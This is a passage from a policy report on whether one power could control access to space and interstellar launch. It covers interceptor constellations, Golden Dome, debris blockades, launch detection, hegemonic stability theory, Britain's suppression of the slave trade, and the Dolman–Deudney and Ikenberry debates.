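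Faster interceptors would reduce the number needed, but each would be much heavier because the extra fuel has to accelerate the rest of the fuel as well. In Wright's calculations, a satellite whose interceptor gains 4.4 kilometres per second weighs 855 kilograms. At 6.6 kilometres per second it weighs about 2.5 tonnes, and at 9.9 kilometres per second it weighs nearly 20 tonnes.

Wright applies this to Brilliant Swarms, a proposal from the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for up to 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kilograms each, costing $25 billion. The part that homes in on the missile would alone weigh about 95 kilograms with its fuel. Even satellites of 240 kilograms, evenly spaced and fired with no time allowed for a decision, would cover less than a quarter of the sky at 45 degrees latitude. Closing the gaps would take about 14,000 of them, and over most of the area they could still engage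 only one missile at a time. Wright concludes that partial coverage amounts to no coverage, because an opponent could track the satellites and launch through a gap.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States was nevertheless trying to build something of this kind. In an executive order of January 2025, President Trump began the missile-defence programme now called Golden Dome and asked for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles in the boost phase. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, plans to complete it in two stages. The first, due by 2028, mainly connects existing systems to defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a rogue state. The second adds newer technology by 2035.

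The orbiting interceptors were still at an early stage in August 2026, when Guetlein announced that twelve contractors had passed ground tests, the first of four milestones in a competition with $3.2 billion in prizes. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027, and large production contracts would come only if the interceptors prove feasible. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports that Guetlein now says the programme will produce the orbital layer only if it is affordable and scalable.

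Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years. The CBO estimates that a system that fully carries out the executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Interceptors account for roughly $840 billion of the CBO's figure, based on the share of about 70% given in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*.

Short-term funding was also uncertain. The Pentagon had asked Congress for $17.1 billion in one-time funding for 2027 and only $398 million through the regular budget. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that in November, Senate appropriators objected that this arrangement threatened the programme and asked for an independent estimate of its cost. They proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not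 Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) describes a political risk too, because the programme's branding ties it so closely to one president.

### Aiming the same weapons at space rockets

Missile-warning satellites detect the bright plume of a rising missile, and space rockets produce a plume too. Some space rockets are old missiles. Russia's Dnepr launcher, for example, uses the first two stages of the SS-18 missile and flies from the same silos. Lair and colleagues warn that a system designed to fire within 15 seconds would leave practically no time for a decision and might attack a peaceful space launch by mistake. A launch controller would attack such launches deliberately, and would avoid several of the difficulties of missile defence.

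It would usually have more time. A large rocket takes about 500 seconds to reach orbit. Suppose that the controller spends the first 100 seconds identifying it and that its interceptors gain 4 kilometres per second. They have 400 seconds left and can cover 1,600 kilometres. For one rocket at a time, launched from anywhere up to the latitude of Russia's Plesetsk spaceport (about 63 degrees north), the formula above gives

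N = 4 × 6,378² × 0.89 / 1,600² ≈ 57.

So fewer than sixty interceptors might be enough, whereas stopping a handful of fast-burning missiles would take thousands. The figure is very rough, because the formula ignores the rocket's own movement and the time an interceptor takes to accelerate. It also depends on the rocket being large and slow. Start-1, a small satellite launcher made from Russia's Topol missile, drops its third stage 211 seconds after lift-off. With the same delay, the controller would have 111 seconds left and need about 735 interceptors. Somebody with a very light payload could choose this kind of rocket because it is harder to intercept.

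The controller also has an easier task than a missile defence, because it only has to keep the payload from reaching space. A missile defence that hits the booster usually leaves the warhead intact, and the warhead may still explode where it lands. If a rocket gets through, the controller may have another chance to stop the payload, because it will probably spend some time in Earth orbit before going further.

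At least one country can already threaten a craft in orbit. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it has weapons there, and its Space Force described ways to disrupt, degrade or even destroy an adversary's capabilities (Salter, 2026, *The tragedy of the orbital commons*). The Air Force Secretary declined to say what the weapons are or how many exist (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026, *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*).

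Stone and colleagues estimate that a system for attempting hard lock-out would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The CBO's figure for Golden Dome's interceptors falls inside that range. Stone and colleagues know of no earlier cost estimate for such a lock-out, though there are many for interceptor constellations. The upper figure averages $80 billion a year, roughly a quarter of one percent of American output. The United States could afford that now, and it would be a minor expense for a country whose economy had outgrown the rest of the world's.

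However, the estimate covers only today's fixed launch sites, and rivals would not keep to those. They could launch from ships or trucks, or send up many rockets at once. They could also use up the interceptors cheaply. Lair and colleagues imagine China regularly firing small research rockets with boosters that resemble a missile's first stage, and each rocket might use up an interceptor. Rivals could also attack the interceptors directly. A 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study put the cost advantage of small ground-launched weapons over undefended orbiting interceptors at about 40 to 1, although the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than the ones it considered.

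Russia has also deployed ground-based lasers that can dazzle satellites, and US officials believe it is working on putting a nuclear weapon in orbit. Detonating one there could immediately disable satellites within line of sight and damage others over time with radiation. Forethought's episode also mentions jamming, hacking and strikes on the leader's launch sites, which would stop the leader from replacing what it had lost.

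A rival that fights back in these ways is at war with the controller, or close to it. The success of a lock-out may therefore depend more on nuclear deterrence than on interceptor design. A country that could not beat the interceptors might still threaten to retaliate on Earth for every rocket it lost, and the controller would have to decide whether stopping one spacecraft was worth that risk.

### Whether debris could close the way out

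A cruder method would be to fill low Earth orbit with so much debris that nothing could get through. Fin Moorhouse examines this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note. The model treats the debris as an evenly spread cloud and asks how much of it a rocket runs into. The expected number of lethal collisions is

E[C] = nσvT,

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed at which rocket and fragments meet, and T is the time the rocket spends in the cloud. The chance of getting through unharmed is e raised to the power −E[C].

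The product nv is the rate at which dangerous fragments cross each square metre, and the fate of existing satellites gives an idea of its size. A satellite with a cross-section of one square metre that could not steer would suffer a lethal collision about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. That is roughly 10⁻¹¹ collisions per square metre per second. Moorhouse gives the rocket a cross-section of 100 square metres and has it cross a layer 1,000 kilometres thick at 2 kilometres per second, which takes 500 seconds. Then

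E[C] = 10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one lethal collision in two million departures. The risk is so small because a departing rocket is exposed for about eight minutes, while a satellite stays among the debris for years.

Debris could become much denser by accident. In a Kessler syndrome, collisions produce fragments that cause further collisions, until the process runs away. Moorhouse thinks this more likely than not within about ten years of an AI-driven industrial boom, if operators keep ignoring disposal rules and nobody gets much better at avoiding debris or clearing it up. Estimates of how much more dangerous a departure would then be are very uncertain, from 5,000 to 5 million times today's level. Moorhouse takes 500,000 as a pessimistic figure, which allows both for a great deal more launching and for collisions that grind the debris down to its most harmful size. The expected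 number of collisions rises to

5 × 10⁻⁷ × 5 × 10⁵ = 0.25.

About 78% of rockets would still get through. Each success would take 1/0.78 ≈ 1.28 attempts on average, so a launcher would need about 28% more rockets. Anyone determined to leave could supply the extra rockets, but losing more than a fifth of the payloads would be damaging if each were unique.

The safety margin beyond this point is not large, because the chance of success falls exponentially as the cloud gets denser. If the cloud were ten times denser again, E[C] would be 2.5, only 8% of rockets would get through, and each success would take about twelve attempts. Moorhouse acknowledges that unprotected launches would become impossible not far beyond the pessimistic case, and that failed rockets would add to the debris.

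The note still gives several reasons to doubt that anybody could deliberately block access to space. Shielding might protect rockets against even large amounts of deliberately released debris. Air resistance gradually clears low orbits, removing the smallest fragments fastest, some within days, so the blockader would have to keep replacing them. Clean-up technology could improve. Orbit also has no equivalent of the Strait of Gibraltar, a narrow passage that all traffic must use. Debris spreads around the whole planet, so a blockade aimed at one country would affect every country and wreck the blockader's own satellites.

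This last problem is especially serious for a launch controller, because the satellites it destroyed would include those it needed to watch for launches. The tactic makes more sense for an actor that already has a self-sustaining base beyond Earth and no longer needs to get past the debris. Moorhouse is somewhat more worried about this case. Such an actor would need large, conspicuous launches to prepare, so other countries would probably have some warning.

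### Departures from the Moon, asteroids and solar orbit

A rival with factories on the Moon or an asteroid can build an interstellar craft there from local material. Escaping the Moon takes a speed of 2.4 kilometres per second, compared with 11.2 for Earth. Because the Moon has no air, an electric track on its surface could throw cargo into space without a rocket plume that satellites could detect. Interceptors in low Earth orbit would be of little use because, at 6 kilometres per second, they would take about 18 hours to reach the Moon.

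*Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known engineering study of what comes next and the source of the 31-year building plan that Stone used to argue for a head start in space. In the plan, builders take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. Fixed launchers, such as long rows of electromagnetic coils, then accelerate the probes, which need fuel only to slow down at the other end. Sending probes to every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the Sun's output. Nobody could do this in secret, because Mercury would gradually disappear and the collectors would glow in the infrared as they shed heat.

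A single fast probe would need far less, but its launch would still be conspicuous. A launcher's average force multiplied by its length must equal the energy it gives the craft, which is 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules for one kilogram at 99% of light speed. Even a track as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would have to push that kilogram with a force of about 3.7 million newtons, roughly 370,000 times its weight on Earth. The push would last just under ten minutes and use an average of about fifty times as much power as humanity does now. If a tenth of that power escaped as heat, the launcher would give off roughly 90,000 times as much power as a kilometre-wide asteroid receives from the Sun near Earth's orbit, and astronomers already routinely find asteroids that size.

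Seeing such a launch would not help much, because it would be over within minutes. The controller would have to find the track while its owner was still building it. A track 150 million kilometres long should be easy to detect, and a shorter one would have to accelerate its payload even harder to reach the same speed.

Slower craft would be harder to detect because launching them takes less energy. At 1% of light speed, a kilogram carries about 4.5 × 10¹² joules, which a large power station generates in 75 minutes. If a working seed can be that light, its launch might go unnoticed, but a heavier seed's launch probably would not. A 500-tonne seed would need at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸ joules to reach the same speed, or about 32 hours of humanity's present energy use. An engine delivering that energy over a year would run at more than 70 billion watts, about 70 times the power of the sunlight that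 falls on the same asteroid. A controller with good infrared telescopes covering the whole sky should be able to spot it. At this speed, a craft of any mass would also take more than four centuries to reach the nearest star, so a faster one might overtake it.

Distance makes it hard to stop a craft after detecting it. Asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit are roughly 600 to 900 million kilometres from Earth. A weapon travelling at 10 kilometres per second would need two to three years to get there, and a craft that spent one year accelerating would already have left. A controller would therefore need inspectors or weapons close to every industrial site in the Solar System, or lasers powerful enough to reach them. Forethought's essay proposes putting enforcers aboard every probe, but that would not remove this need.

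Keeping rivals from building anything in space in the first place would be much easier. As long as all heavy industry is on Earth, everything a rival needs in space has to leave Earth on a rocket, so a controller has only one planet to watch. This advantage lasts until a rival has a settlement in space that no longer depends on supplies from Earth.

### How likely a lasting lock-out is

Stone and colleagues treat rocket launches from Earth as the chokepoint. For a lock-out to be decisive, they argue, the leader would have to maintain it until its own industry in space outgrew the rest of the world. Everyone else would have strong reasons to break the lock-out before then, since their position would get worse every year.

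Their 5% estimate for a decisive strategic advantage refers to this outcome. They give about 10% to a future in which space matters but only reflects the balance of power on Earth. They give the remaining 85% to a middle case, in which growth in space gives the first mover a large lead and lock-out adds slightly to that lead, but a well-resourced follower could still recover. All three figures are the researchers' own judgements rather than the output of a model.

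The 85% covers the case in which the follower can still reach space and the leader therefore lacks launch control, so it should not be read as a forecast that lock-out will probably succeed. The leader might well be the first to send a craft to another star, but it could not stop the follower from sending one too. The 5% would be too low for an actor that had already outgrown everyone else on Earth before it tried to close off space. Its rivals would have far less to spend on the salvos and anti-satellite weapons that might break a lock-out, although rivals with nuclear weapons could still threaten to use them.

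## Why a dominant power might enforce restraint and exempt itself

A power strong enough to stop other countries' launches would still have to decide whether doing so was worth the expense and the risk of war, and whether to hold back its own craft. The usual explanation of why a strong state would take on such a job is hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international order is most likely when one state is strong enough to supply and enforce it. The theory is much less helpful on whether that state would obey its own rules.

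### Why one strong state might pay for order

The theory began with *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger's history of the 1930s slump. He argued that the slump was so deep and long because the world economy had no stabiliser, a country that would keep buying other countries' unsold goods, go on lending abroad in bad times and supply cash in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States could afford to but was unwilling.

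Stability of this kind is a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they paid for it. Assadi treats protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes the same way. Each country would like the others to pay, so possibly nobody does. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described an exception, the "privileged group", in which one member gains so much from the good that it will pay the whole cost. A large shipping company might build a lighthouse for this reason, even though small boats will use it for free.

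The political scientist Stephen Krasner applied the idea to trade in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976). He argued that states want political power, national income, growth and social stability, and that a large, advanced economy uses its strength to open markets because it can pursue all of these aims through them. This prediction fitted about half of the six periods he examined from 1820 onwards. The exceptions included Britain, which kept its markets open after it had lost its lead, and the United States, which raised tariffs between the world wars, when it was already the strongest economy. Krasner explained these exceptions by arguing that policies lag behind power until a crisis forces a change.

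Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) describes a less generous hegemon. In his account, the winners of great wars write the rules to suit themselves. They supply security and protect property, much as a government does, in return for revenue and obedience. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separates this "coercive" strand of the theory from a "benevolent" one. A benevolent hegemon bears the burden of maintaining order and everyone else benefits, while a coercive hegemon makes the others contribute, possibly more than the order is worth to them.

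### Whether order needs a hegemon

Snidal points out that both strands assume that the issue is a public good and that states cannot act collectively. Many international issues aren't public goods, which limits where the theory applies. The second assumption is more clearly mistaken, because a few large states might each gain enough from a public good to provide it together.

Another objection is that states have their own reasons to want agreed rules and organisations, as Keohane argued in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) and at greater length in *After Hegemony* (1984). Such arrangements make bargaining easier and help each member find out who is cheating. They are also easier to keep than to create, so rules that a hegemon set up may outlast its dominance.

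Later evidence mostly favours the critics, at least for trade and money. Timothy McKeown's 1983 study of nineteenth-century tariffs found that Britain rarely used its power to push other European countries towards free trade. Even at its financial peak, Britain sometimes needed rescuing, as in the Baring crisis of 1890, when the Bank of England obtained gold from France and Russia. After 1945 the American share of the world economy shrank for decades, yet governments went on cutting tariffs and founded the World Trade Organization in 1995. The theory still shaped the debate for a long time. In *Hegemonic stability theory*, Webb and Krasner (1989) called it American political scientists' most prominent approach to economic relations between the rich capitalist countries since 1945, useful both as a guide and as a foil for other explanations.

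Keohane's argument applies less well to launches than to trade. A country that breaks a trade agreement will want others later, and its partners can retaliate in the meantime, but a country that has launched a fleet of self-copying probes may need nothing further from anyone. Cooperation without a hegemon would have to depend on catching cheats while they are still building. That might be possible for large launchers, which would be hard to hide, but it leaves much less room for mistakes than trade does.

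### Who would pay for a launch ban

An example with numbers invented for this report shows how the theory applies to launches. Suppose waiting is worth 100 to the world and enforcing the wait takes resources worth 20. If nobody enforces it, somebody launches and everyone gets nothing. A hegemon that receives 30 of the 100 will enforce the wait on its own, because it still comes out 30 − 20 = 10 ahead. Everyone else shares the other 70 without contributing.

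Now suppose there is no hegemon, and six powers each receive 15 from a ban. None will pay the full cost of 20 alone, because it would lose 5. But if three split the cost equally, each gains about 8.3, which illustrates Snidal's point that a ban doesn't need a hegemon. This arrangement is a little unstable, because any two of the three would still gain 5 each if they split the cost between themselves. The third may therefore drop out and receive its 15 without paying. A group of two is more stable, because the ban collapses if either member leaves.

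So far the hegemon has been waiting along with everyone else. Suppose instead that launching alone is worth 50 to it. It has to pay for enforcement in either case, because it gets the 50 only if nobody else launches. Its choices are then:

enforce and wait: 30 − 20 = 10

enforce and launch: 50 − 20 = 30.

The dominant power stops the others and then launches. The others lose their entire benefit of 70, and the world's total benefit is 30 instead of 80.

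A power's willingness to pay for enforcement is weak evidence that it intends to wait. If waiting were worth only 15 to a state and launching alone were worth 50, the state would pay 20 for a ban on everyone else but not for a ban that also applied to itself.

Keeping rivals out of space altogether makes enforcement cheaper, because the hegemon then only has to watch Earth. It also makes launching alone more valuable, because no rival can race the hegemon's craft to the stars or attack its industry in space. Suppose exclusion cuts the cost of enforcement from 20 to 5 and raises the value of launching alone from 50 to 70.

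| | Enforcement cost | Hegemon's net gain if it waits | Hegemon's net gain if it launches | Gain from breaking its own ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals have industry in space | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Rivals can't leave Earth | 5 | 25 | 65 | 40 |

The hegemon now gains more than twice as much from waiting as before, but its reward for cheating has also doubled. The benefits of waiting reach everyone, as a theory of public goods requires, so the theory explains why the hegemon enforces restraint. But the hegemon can keep the opportunity to launch for itself, and the theory doesn't explain why it exempts itself from the restraint.

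A large enough penalty would deter the hegemon from launching. In the first row of the table, the penalty would have to exceed 20, and it might be a revolt at home or a nuclear threat from abroad. The other countries could also pay the hegemon to wait. They stand to lose 70, so they could offer 25 and still keep 45. But the hegemon could take the money and launch the next day, so the others would have to pay in instalments or find institutions that could bind it.

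A hegemon that has excluded its rivals doesn't have to fear that someone else will launch first, and that fear causes much of the pressure to launch early. It would lose very little by waiting another decade to learn what was worth doing, and it could still launch afterwards. This is a reason for optimism that the numbers also leave out. It might persuade an institution that expects to last, but it might not persuade a ruler who is 75 or who expects to lose the next election.

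### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is probably the best historical test, because a leading naval power gave up a profitable activity and then spent decades making others give it up. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. When Parliament banned the trade in 1807, British ships had recently been carrying 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. The campaign lasted until 1867, when Cuba, the last large importer, banned further imports. About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, most of them from disease.

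Kaufmann and Pape estimate the economic cost at 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years, nearly eight times the share that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Only 0.05% went on enforcement, meaning diplomacy, courts and warships. Most of the rest was the price of Britain's own abstention:

- 0.55% in lost slave trading and supplies to slave traders
- 0.54% in lost exports to the British West Indies
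- 0.24% in dearer sugar for British consumers
- 0.23% in lost business carrying sugar.

Smaller items include the £20 million that Parliament voted in 1833 to compensate slave owners. The full list adds up to 1.95%, which exceeds the published total of 1.78% by exactly the figure for lost exports to West Africa, so the table may count those exports twice. Based on the published total, abstaining cost Britain about 35 times as much as policing everyone else.

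If Britain had stopped foreign slavers but let its own continue, it could have avoided nearly all of this cost and might have gained a monopoly as well. It faced much the same temptation as the imaginary hegemon and mostly resisted it for sixty years, so a dominant power does not always exempt itself.

Hegemonic stability theory doesn't explain why Britain persisted, because the country made no material gain to justify the cost. Kaufmann and Pape explain it through domestic politics. The core of the antislavery movement was Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who saw slavery as part of a wider corruption of English society and feared that God would punish the nation for it. They were never close to a majority, but after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21% of voters. The gap between the two main parties was usually between 4 and 16 points, so neither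 could safely offend them. In 1841 a government fell because 33 of its own members of Parliament deserted it after it proposed to admit foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves, on equal terms. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain between a moral minority and politicians who need its votes a "saintly logroll".

Other research points to conviction as the motive. Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols and found that ideology was the dominant influence on support for the patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Kaufmann and Pape suggest that the lack of foreign help may have strengthened British resolve. A country acting alone can treat the effort as a matter of national pride, whereas countries that share a burden tend to ask whether they are doing more than their share.

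Britain's self-denial was incomplete. In 1846 it dropped its higher duties on foreign sugar, and British shoppers bought more sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil. Partly as a result, slave exports from West Africa rose above 78,000 a year by the end of the decade, close to their all-time peak.

The campaign also shows that even a strong navy can fail to stop a large trade. Traders shipped an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. Slavers who feared a British search changed flags, often to that of the United States. Britain was willing to use force on weaker countries but was much more careful with strong ones. It authorised its navy to search Portuguese ships in 1839, and in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships. But French anger forced it to suspend a search agreement in 1845, and it backed down before the United States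 in 1841 and again in 1858.

Scholars disagree about what was decisive in ending the slave trade. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, describes international treaties, which national and international courts enforced, as a linchpin of the effort. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, and they treat the international law of the time mainly as an obstacle, because it protected merchant ships from foreign navies. Both accounts could be partly right, since the British navy was already strong enough to stop foreign ships and treaties gave it the legal right to do so. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the same history that liberals should use force sparingly and look harder at the alternatives, without expecting those to be easy.

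Launch control differs from Britain's suppression of the slave trade in several ways. Britain could fail half a million times a decade and still succeed in the end, because the trade needed new voyages every year, whereas a single failure of a launch ban may be permanent. Britain also gave up its own trade before it policed other countries', which gave foreigners evidence that it was sincere, although many remained suspicious. A launch controller would stop everyone else first and could delay the decision about its own launches until nobody could object.

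In another respect, restraint would be easier for a launch controller than it was for Britain. Competitors who still used slaves took Britain's markets, and its share of world sugar production fell from 55% to 15% by 1850. A controller that stopped every launch could wait without any competitor getting ahead of it.

The biggest difference is probably political. British abolitionists collected nearly 1.5 million signatures in 1833, about twice the number of voters in Britain. No movement of that size is asking anyone to leave the stars alone, and a dictatorship or an AI company might have no voters for it to organise. Kaufmann and Pape also warn that the next costly moral campaign may come from a single powerful state with parochial beliefs, and that outsiders may not welcome it. A power might forbid launches for religious or nationalist reasons and later permit its own for the same reasons.

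### Dolman's gatekeeper

The idea that one country should control orbit for everyone's good is older than space travel. In 1952 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun proposed a nuclear-armed American space station that would preserve the peace by watching the whole Earth, and argued that somebody else, probably the Soviet Union, would build one if the United States didn't. *In Search of Global Security* (McKenna, 2021) traces the idea of space dominance to this proposal.

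The fullest version comes from Everett Dolman, who taught strategy at a US Air Force school. Dolman (2002), in *Astropolitik*, sets out three steps for the United States:

- It withdraws from the existing treaties on space and announces a free-market system of property there.
- It seizes military control of low Earth orbit, using orbiting lasers or interceptors to keep out other countries' weapons and to destroy anti-satellite sites on the ground.
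- It creates a national agency to coordinate its civilian, commercial and military space programmes and to build public support.

Other countries could still trade in space, but only if they gave notice of each craft's mission and flight plan. Dolman describes this as, in effect, "a police blockade of all current spaceports".

Dolman wants more activity in space, and the proposal contains no plan to delay interstellar launches. But a power that can refuse any flight plan can refuse a starship's, and under this scheme nobody reviews that power's own flights. American policy had already moved in this direction. Dolman notes that the Clinton administration's space policy rejected all claims of sovereignty over outer space but treated interference with space systems as an infringement of sovereign rights.

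Dolman's main argument is that somebody will put weapons in space sooner or later. If the United States does it first, while it has no serious rival, others will see that they can't catch up and won't try. A little violence now would prevent a much larger war later. If one state must dominate, Dolman adds, it should be a liberal democracy whose government answers to its people. American control could eventually count as a public good, because an orbital shield could destroy any missile crossing a border, for example in a war between India and Pakistan, whichever side fired first.

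The claim that rivals would give up relies partly on an analogy with the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the United States lets everyone use free, and which had supposedly discouraged other countries from building their own. But the European Union and China have since built complete systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia has restored its own, largely because they did not want to depend on one that the American military controls. Countries that will spend billions to avoid relying on a foreign navigation signal are unlikely to accept a foreign blockade of their spaceports.

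Dolman does not claim that the United States has a right to dominate space. He takes his reasoning from the Melian Dialogue, the Greek historian Thucydides' account of Athenian envoys telling the small neutral island of Melos to submit because Athens was stronger. Melos refused, and the Athenians besieged it, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Athens was a democracy, which counts against the view that democracies make benign hegemons. Dolman replies that Athens was a mob democracy running an empire of dependent states, while the United States lives under the rule of law. The reply is fair but limited, because American law mainly protects people inside the United States.

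Havercroft and Duvall take this objection further in *Critical astropolitics*. They regard the plan as a new form of empire because most of the people subject to the gatekeeper would have no vote in its decisions. They also find Dolman inconsistent, because he argues that rival states can't sustain cooperation but then promises mutual gains once one of them has taken control.

Other critics think the plan would bring about the conflict it predicts. In *New Frontiers, Old Realities* (2012), Dolman forecast a war between the United States and China over control of space. Burris, an Air Force lawyer, replies in *Astroimpolitic* (2013) that Chinese strategists read such articles and may take them as a guide to American intentions, so talk of an inevitable war could help start one. Burris also complains that Dolman ignores nuclear deterrence and never explains what the war would be about. Space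 hegemony had gained little support even under President George W. Bush, whose administration withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences.

### Deudney's objections and what a defender can answer

The political scientist Daniel Deudney opposes almost all of Dolman's programme. In *Dark Skies* (2020), as McKenna summarises it, Deudney calls a ring of orbiting interceptors "starkly utopian", because rival states would disrupt it or deploy their own. Misfires and accidents could start a war, and control would pass to the technicians who ran the system. Deudney thinks success would be even worse, because whoever controlled orbit would stand at the top of a world hierarchy, with surveillance tools that no earlier tyranny had. He thinks planetary rule by one state would be a catastrophe. In a review of the book, Bleddyn Bowen highlights Deudney's charge that many visions of the future in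 space discount the potential for violence and totalitarianism.

Deudney would keep the system of independent states and add restraints to it. His proposals include joint scientific projects, a stronger Outer Space Treaty, limits on testing anti-satellite weapons and a ban on ballistic missiles. Countries would share the work of diverting dangerous asteroids, for instance, and agree not to do it alone.

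McKenna finds both programmes flawed but partly defends Dolman. The American constitution divides power and allows errors to be corrected, so even an American empire in space might spread democratic habits. A plan that might end wars between states also deserves careful consideration, because it could save a great many lives. But McKenna accepts that rivals would respond to any bid for dominance, and that the attempt could lead nuclear powers to the brink of war.

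Dolman also points out that the United States did not use nuclear weapons to destroy the Soviet Union, although it was for a time the only country that had them and kept a large advantage until at least 1963. (Dolman dates the end of the monopoly to 1951, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.) This is evidence of restraint, but it only partly fits the case of a power controlling interstellar launch. The United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, so it never had to decide what to allow itself while holding back a rival for decades.

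A defender can also question whether Deudney's alternative would work. McKenna doubts that states could ban new weapons while developing tools to move asteroids, which Deudney admits might become the most powerful weapon of mass destruction ever devised. A promise to act only together also could not guarantee that nobody would act alone. This problem is especially serious for settlement, which Deudney thinks humanity should avoid entirely, or at least for several centuries, according to a response to the book in The Space Review. A ban that long would have to bind every country with a rocket, including those that had changed their minds, but Deudney does not want anyone to be strong enough to enforce it.

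Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how dominance arises. Deudney's warning that rivals would fight back is very convincing for a country that, like the United States today, faces other nuclear powers with their own space programmes. It would be less convincing if AI had already let one economy outgrow all the others, but the danger of despotism would then be greater, because hardly anyone outside the dominant country could resist it.

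The history of the Outer Space Treaty suggests that other countries have a better chance of getting a leading power to accept limits on itself before it becomes dominant. Dolman regards the treaty as a product of Cold War rivalry, in which each superpower mainly wanted to deny territory to the other. McKenna gives more weight to sincere efforts at disarmament, and points out that President Eisenhower proposed in 1960 that the United Nations verify spacecraft launches. In Deudney's simpler explanation, the treaty banned territorial claims because neither superpower knew in 1967 which of them would reach the Moon first, and both preferred giving up their claims to the risk of coming second. A power that already controlled everyone's access to space would have no such uncertainty, and so would have less reason to accept limits.

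## How superiority could be turned into accepted rules

A dominant power that relied on force alone to keep other countries from launching would have to keep replacing its interceptors and live with threats of retaliation. Its rivals would try to escape its control for as long as they saw its decisions as an imposition. If they came to accept its rules, it could control launches more cheaply and perhaps for longer. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry has the best-known account of how a leading state can win that acceptance, and the United States has tried something like it with nuclear energy, communications satellites and the Moon.

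### Restraint in return for consent

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asks what the winners of great wars did with their sudden lead in 1815, 1919 and 1945. A winner can dominate the other states, withdraw from their affairs, or try to build an order they will support. To build such an order, the leader accepts limits on its own power, usually by joining institutions that give weaker states a say. In return, the weaker states commit to rules that suit the leader and will still apply after its lead has shrunk.

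Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. The loser of an election can accept defeat because the winner's powers are limited and there will be another election. Interstellar launch fits this model badly, because the winner of a race to launch might keep its gains forever. Rules on launches would therefore have to restrain the leader before it launched.

Any government can promise restraint, so weaker states need a reason to believe the promise. Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, argues that much of that reason comes from domestic politics. Outsiders can watch an open democracy debate its plans, and allied governments can lobby its officials and legislators. Shared institutions then make it slower and harder to change policy. Britain had less success in 1815 because most of its partners were autocracies, and nobody could rely on the Russian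 tsar's personal and eccentric foreign policy. After 1945 the main partners were democracies, and the United States joined them in NATO and a series of economic bodies. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but is sceptical of its central idea, that such institutions can bind states.

The effect of a very large lead is less clear. *After Victory* treats it as an advantage, since a stronger leader has more to offer and weaker states have more to fear without an agreement. But *Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005), written when the United States had no serious rival, describes how superiority can weaken the bargain. A state that can manage without an agreement has little reason to make concessions. No opposing coalition can push it to compromise, and countries that no longer need protection from a common enemy get less from following it.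 The leader may then prefer a "hub and spoke" system, in which it deals with each country separately and keeps its freedom of action.

American policy after 1945 took both forms. In Europe, the United States wanted to unite the western half of the continent, anchor Germany in it and keep communism out. It could not do all this by command, so it accepted the constraints of NATO. In East Asia it was even more dominant but wanted less, so it made a separate pact with each ally. To accept similar constraints, a launch controller would have to want something from other countries that it couldn't just take, such as access for inspectors or an end to nuclear threats.

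Ikenberry adds that a leader who expects to decline has a reason to write rules early, while it can still get good terms. The AI-driven growth that Davidson describes would reverse this incentive. A country that expects its share of world output to rise from 60% to 98% can get better terms by waiting, and may eventually not need an agreement.

### The nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some people wanted it to use that position to create a world government. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among the first. *The Bomb and Civilization* (Russell, 1945) called the destruction of Hiroshima both a scientific triumph and a political and moral failure. According to a commentary from McMaster University, he considered a voluntary contract in which all nations would surrender their power and, as the next best solution, an American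 seizure of world power by force. He set both aside and ended by hoping that another world war would leave one state strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe".

Scholars still argue about how far Russell went after that. In a letter of 1 September 1945, recorded in a chronology from the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote that preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate it. Perkins (1994) distinguishes a call for war from the position Russell took in the next few years, that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it agreed to international control of atomic energy. The threat might work without any fighting, but if it failed, the West would have to start a war or admit that it had been bluffing.

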